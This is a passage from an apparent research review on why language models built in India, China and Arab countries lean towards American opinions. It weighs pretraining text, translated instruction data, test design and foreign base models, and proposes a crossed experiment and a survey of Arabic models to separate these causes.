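| Translated or machine-written instruction data | Instructions and replies written by local people |
| Test design | Another language, wording or answer format, with no retraining |

Agarwal and colleagues favour a shortage of local text as the explanation. Western internet users wrote most of the text on which developers pretrain models, and a small amount of added Indian text may not be enough to offset it. Sukiennik and colleagues found that models imitated a country better when more web content was in its main language, but this result depends heavily on the United States, which is far ahead on both measures. Developers can evidently shift a model's values by choosing its pretraining text. DeepSeek filtered US-specific views out of the data for its V2 model, which then did worse on tests of American values, according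 to *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026). A shortage of local text is a less convincing explanation for Chinese models, since Chinese companies have an enormous amount of Chinese text.

The instruction data could affect both groups. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra had machine-translated English instruction sets, which would carry American assumptions into Hindi. Haslett and colleagues speculate that the companies behind the Chinese models may have trained on the output of American ones, or copied an American approach to making models harmless. Bhatia and colleagues showed that instruction data can set a model's opinions early in training, so the instruction-data explanation has experimental support that the others lack for this kind of question.

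Testing in English can't explain much of the lean by itself. Agarwal and colleagues also asked the opinion questions in Hindi, which moved the Indian models' normalised scores towards India by only 0.06 on average, and Haslett and colleagues found similarly small effects with Chinese. The fixed answer options may matter more. *Calibrated to Whom?* cites evidence that models can answer differently when they respond in their own words.

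The evidence on inheritance is weakest because almost nobody has compared different base models given the same later training. Before normalisation, Krutrim-2 leaned towards American opinion as much as Sarvam-M did, and Agarwal and colleagues believe that Krutrim-2's Indian developer pretrained it from scratch. If so, a model can lean towards American opinion without a foreign base, though a foreign base could still add to the effect.

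A crossed experiment like those on cognitive biases could separate the four explanations. Researchers would start with an American base model, a Chinese one and one trained from scratch in the country concerned. They would make two versions of each, one with additional training on the same local text and one without, then fine-tune each version separately on translated and locally written instructions, giving 12 models. Asking all 12 the same questions in English and the local language, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, would show which change moves them closest to national opinion.

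An easier first step would be to survey existing Arabic models. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) lists ALLaM and Jais 2 as trained from scratch, the first Fanar model as built on Gemma, Karnak on Qwen, and the second AceGPT on Llama. If ALLaM and Jais 2 expressed values as Western as those of the other models, the foreign base models would probably not be the main cause. If their values were less Western, the reason could be either their pretraining or their instruction data, because each developer chose both.
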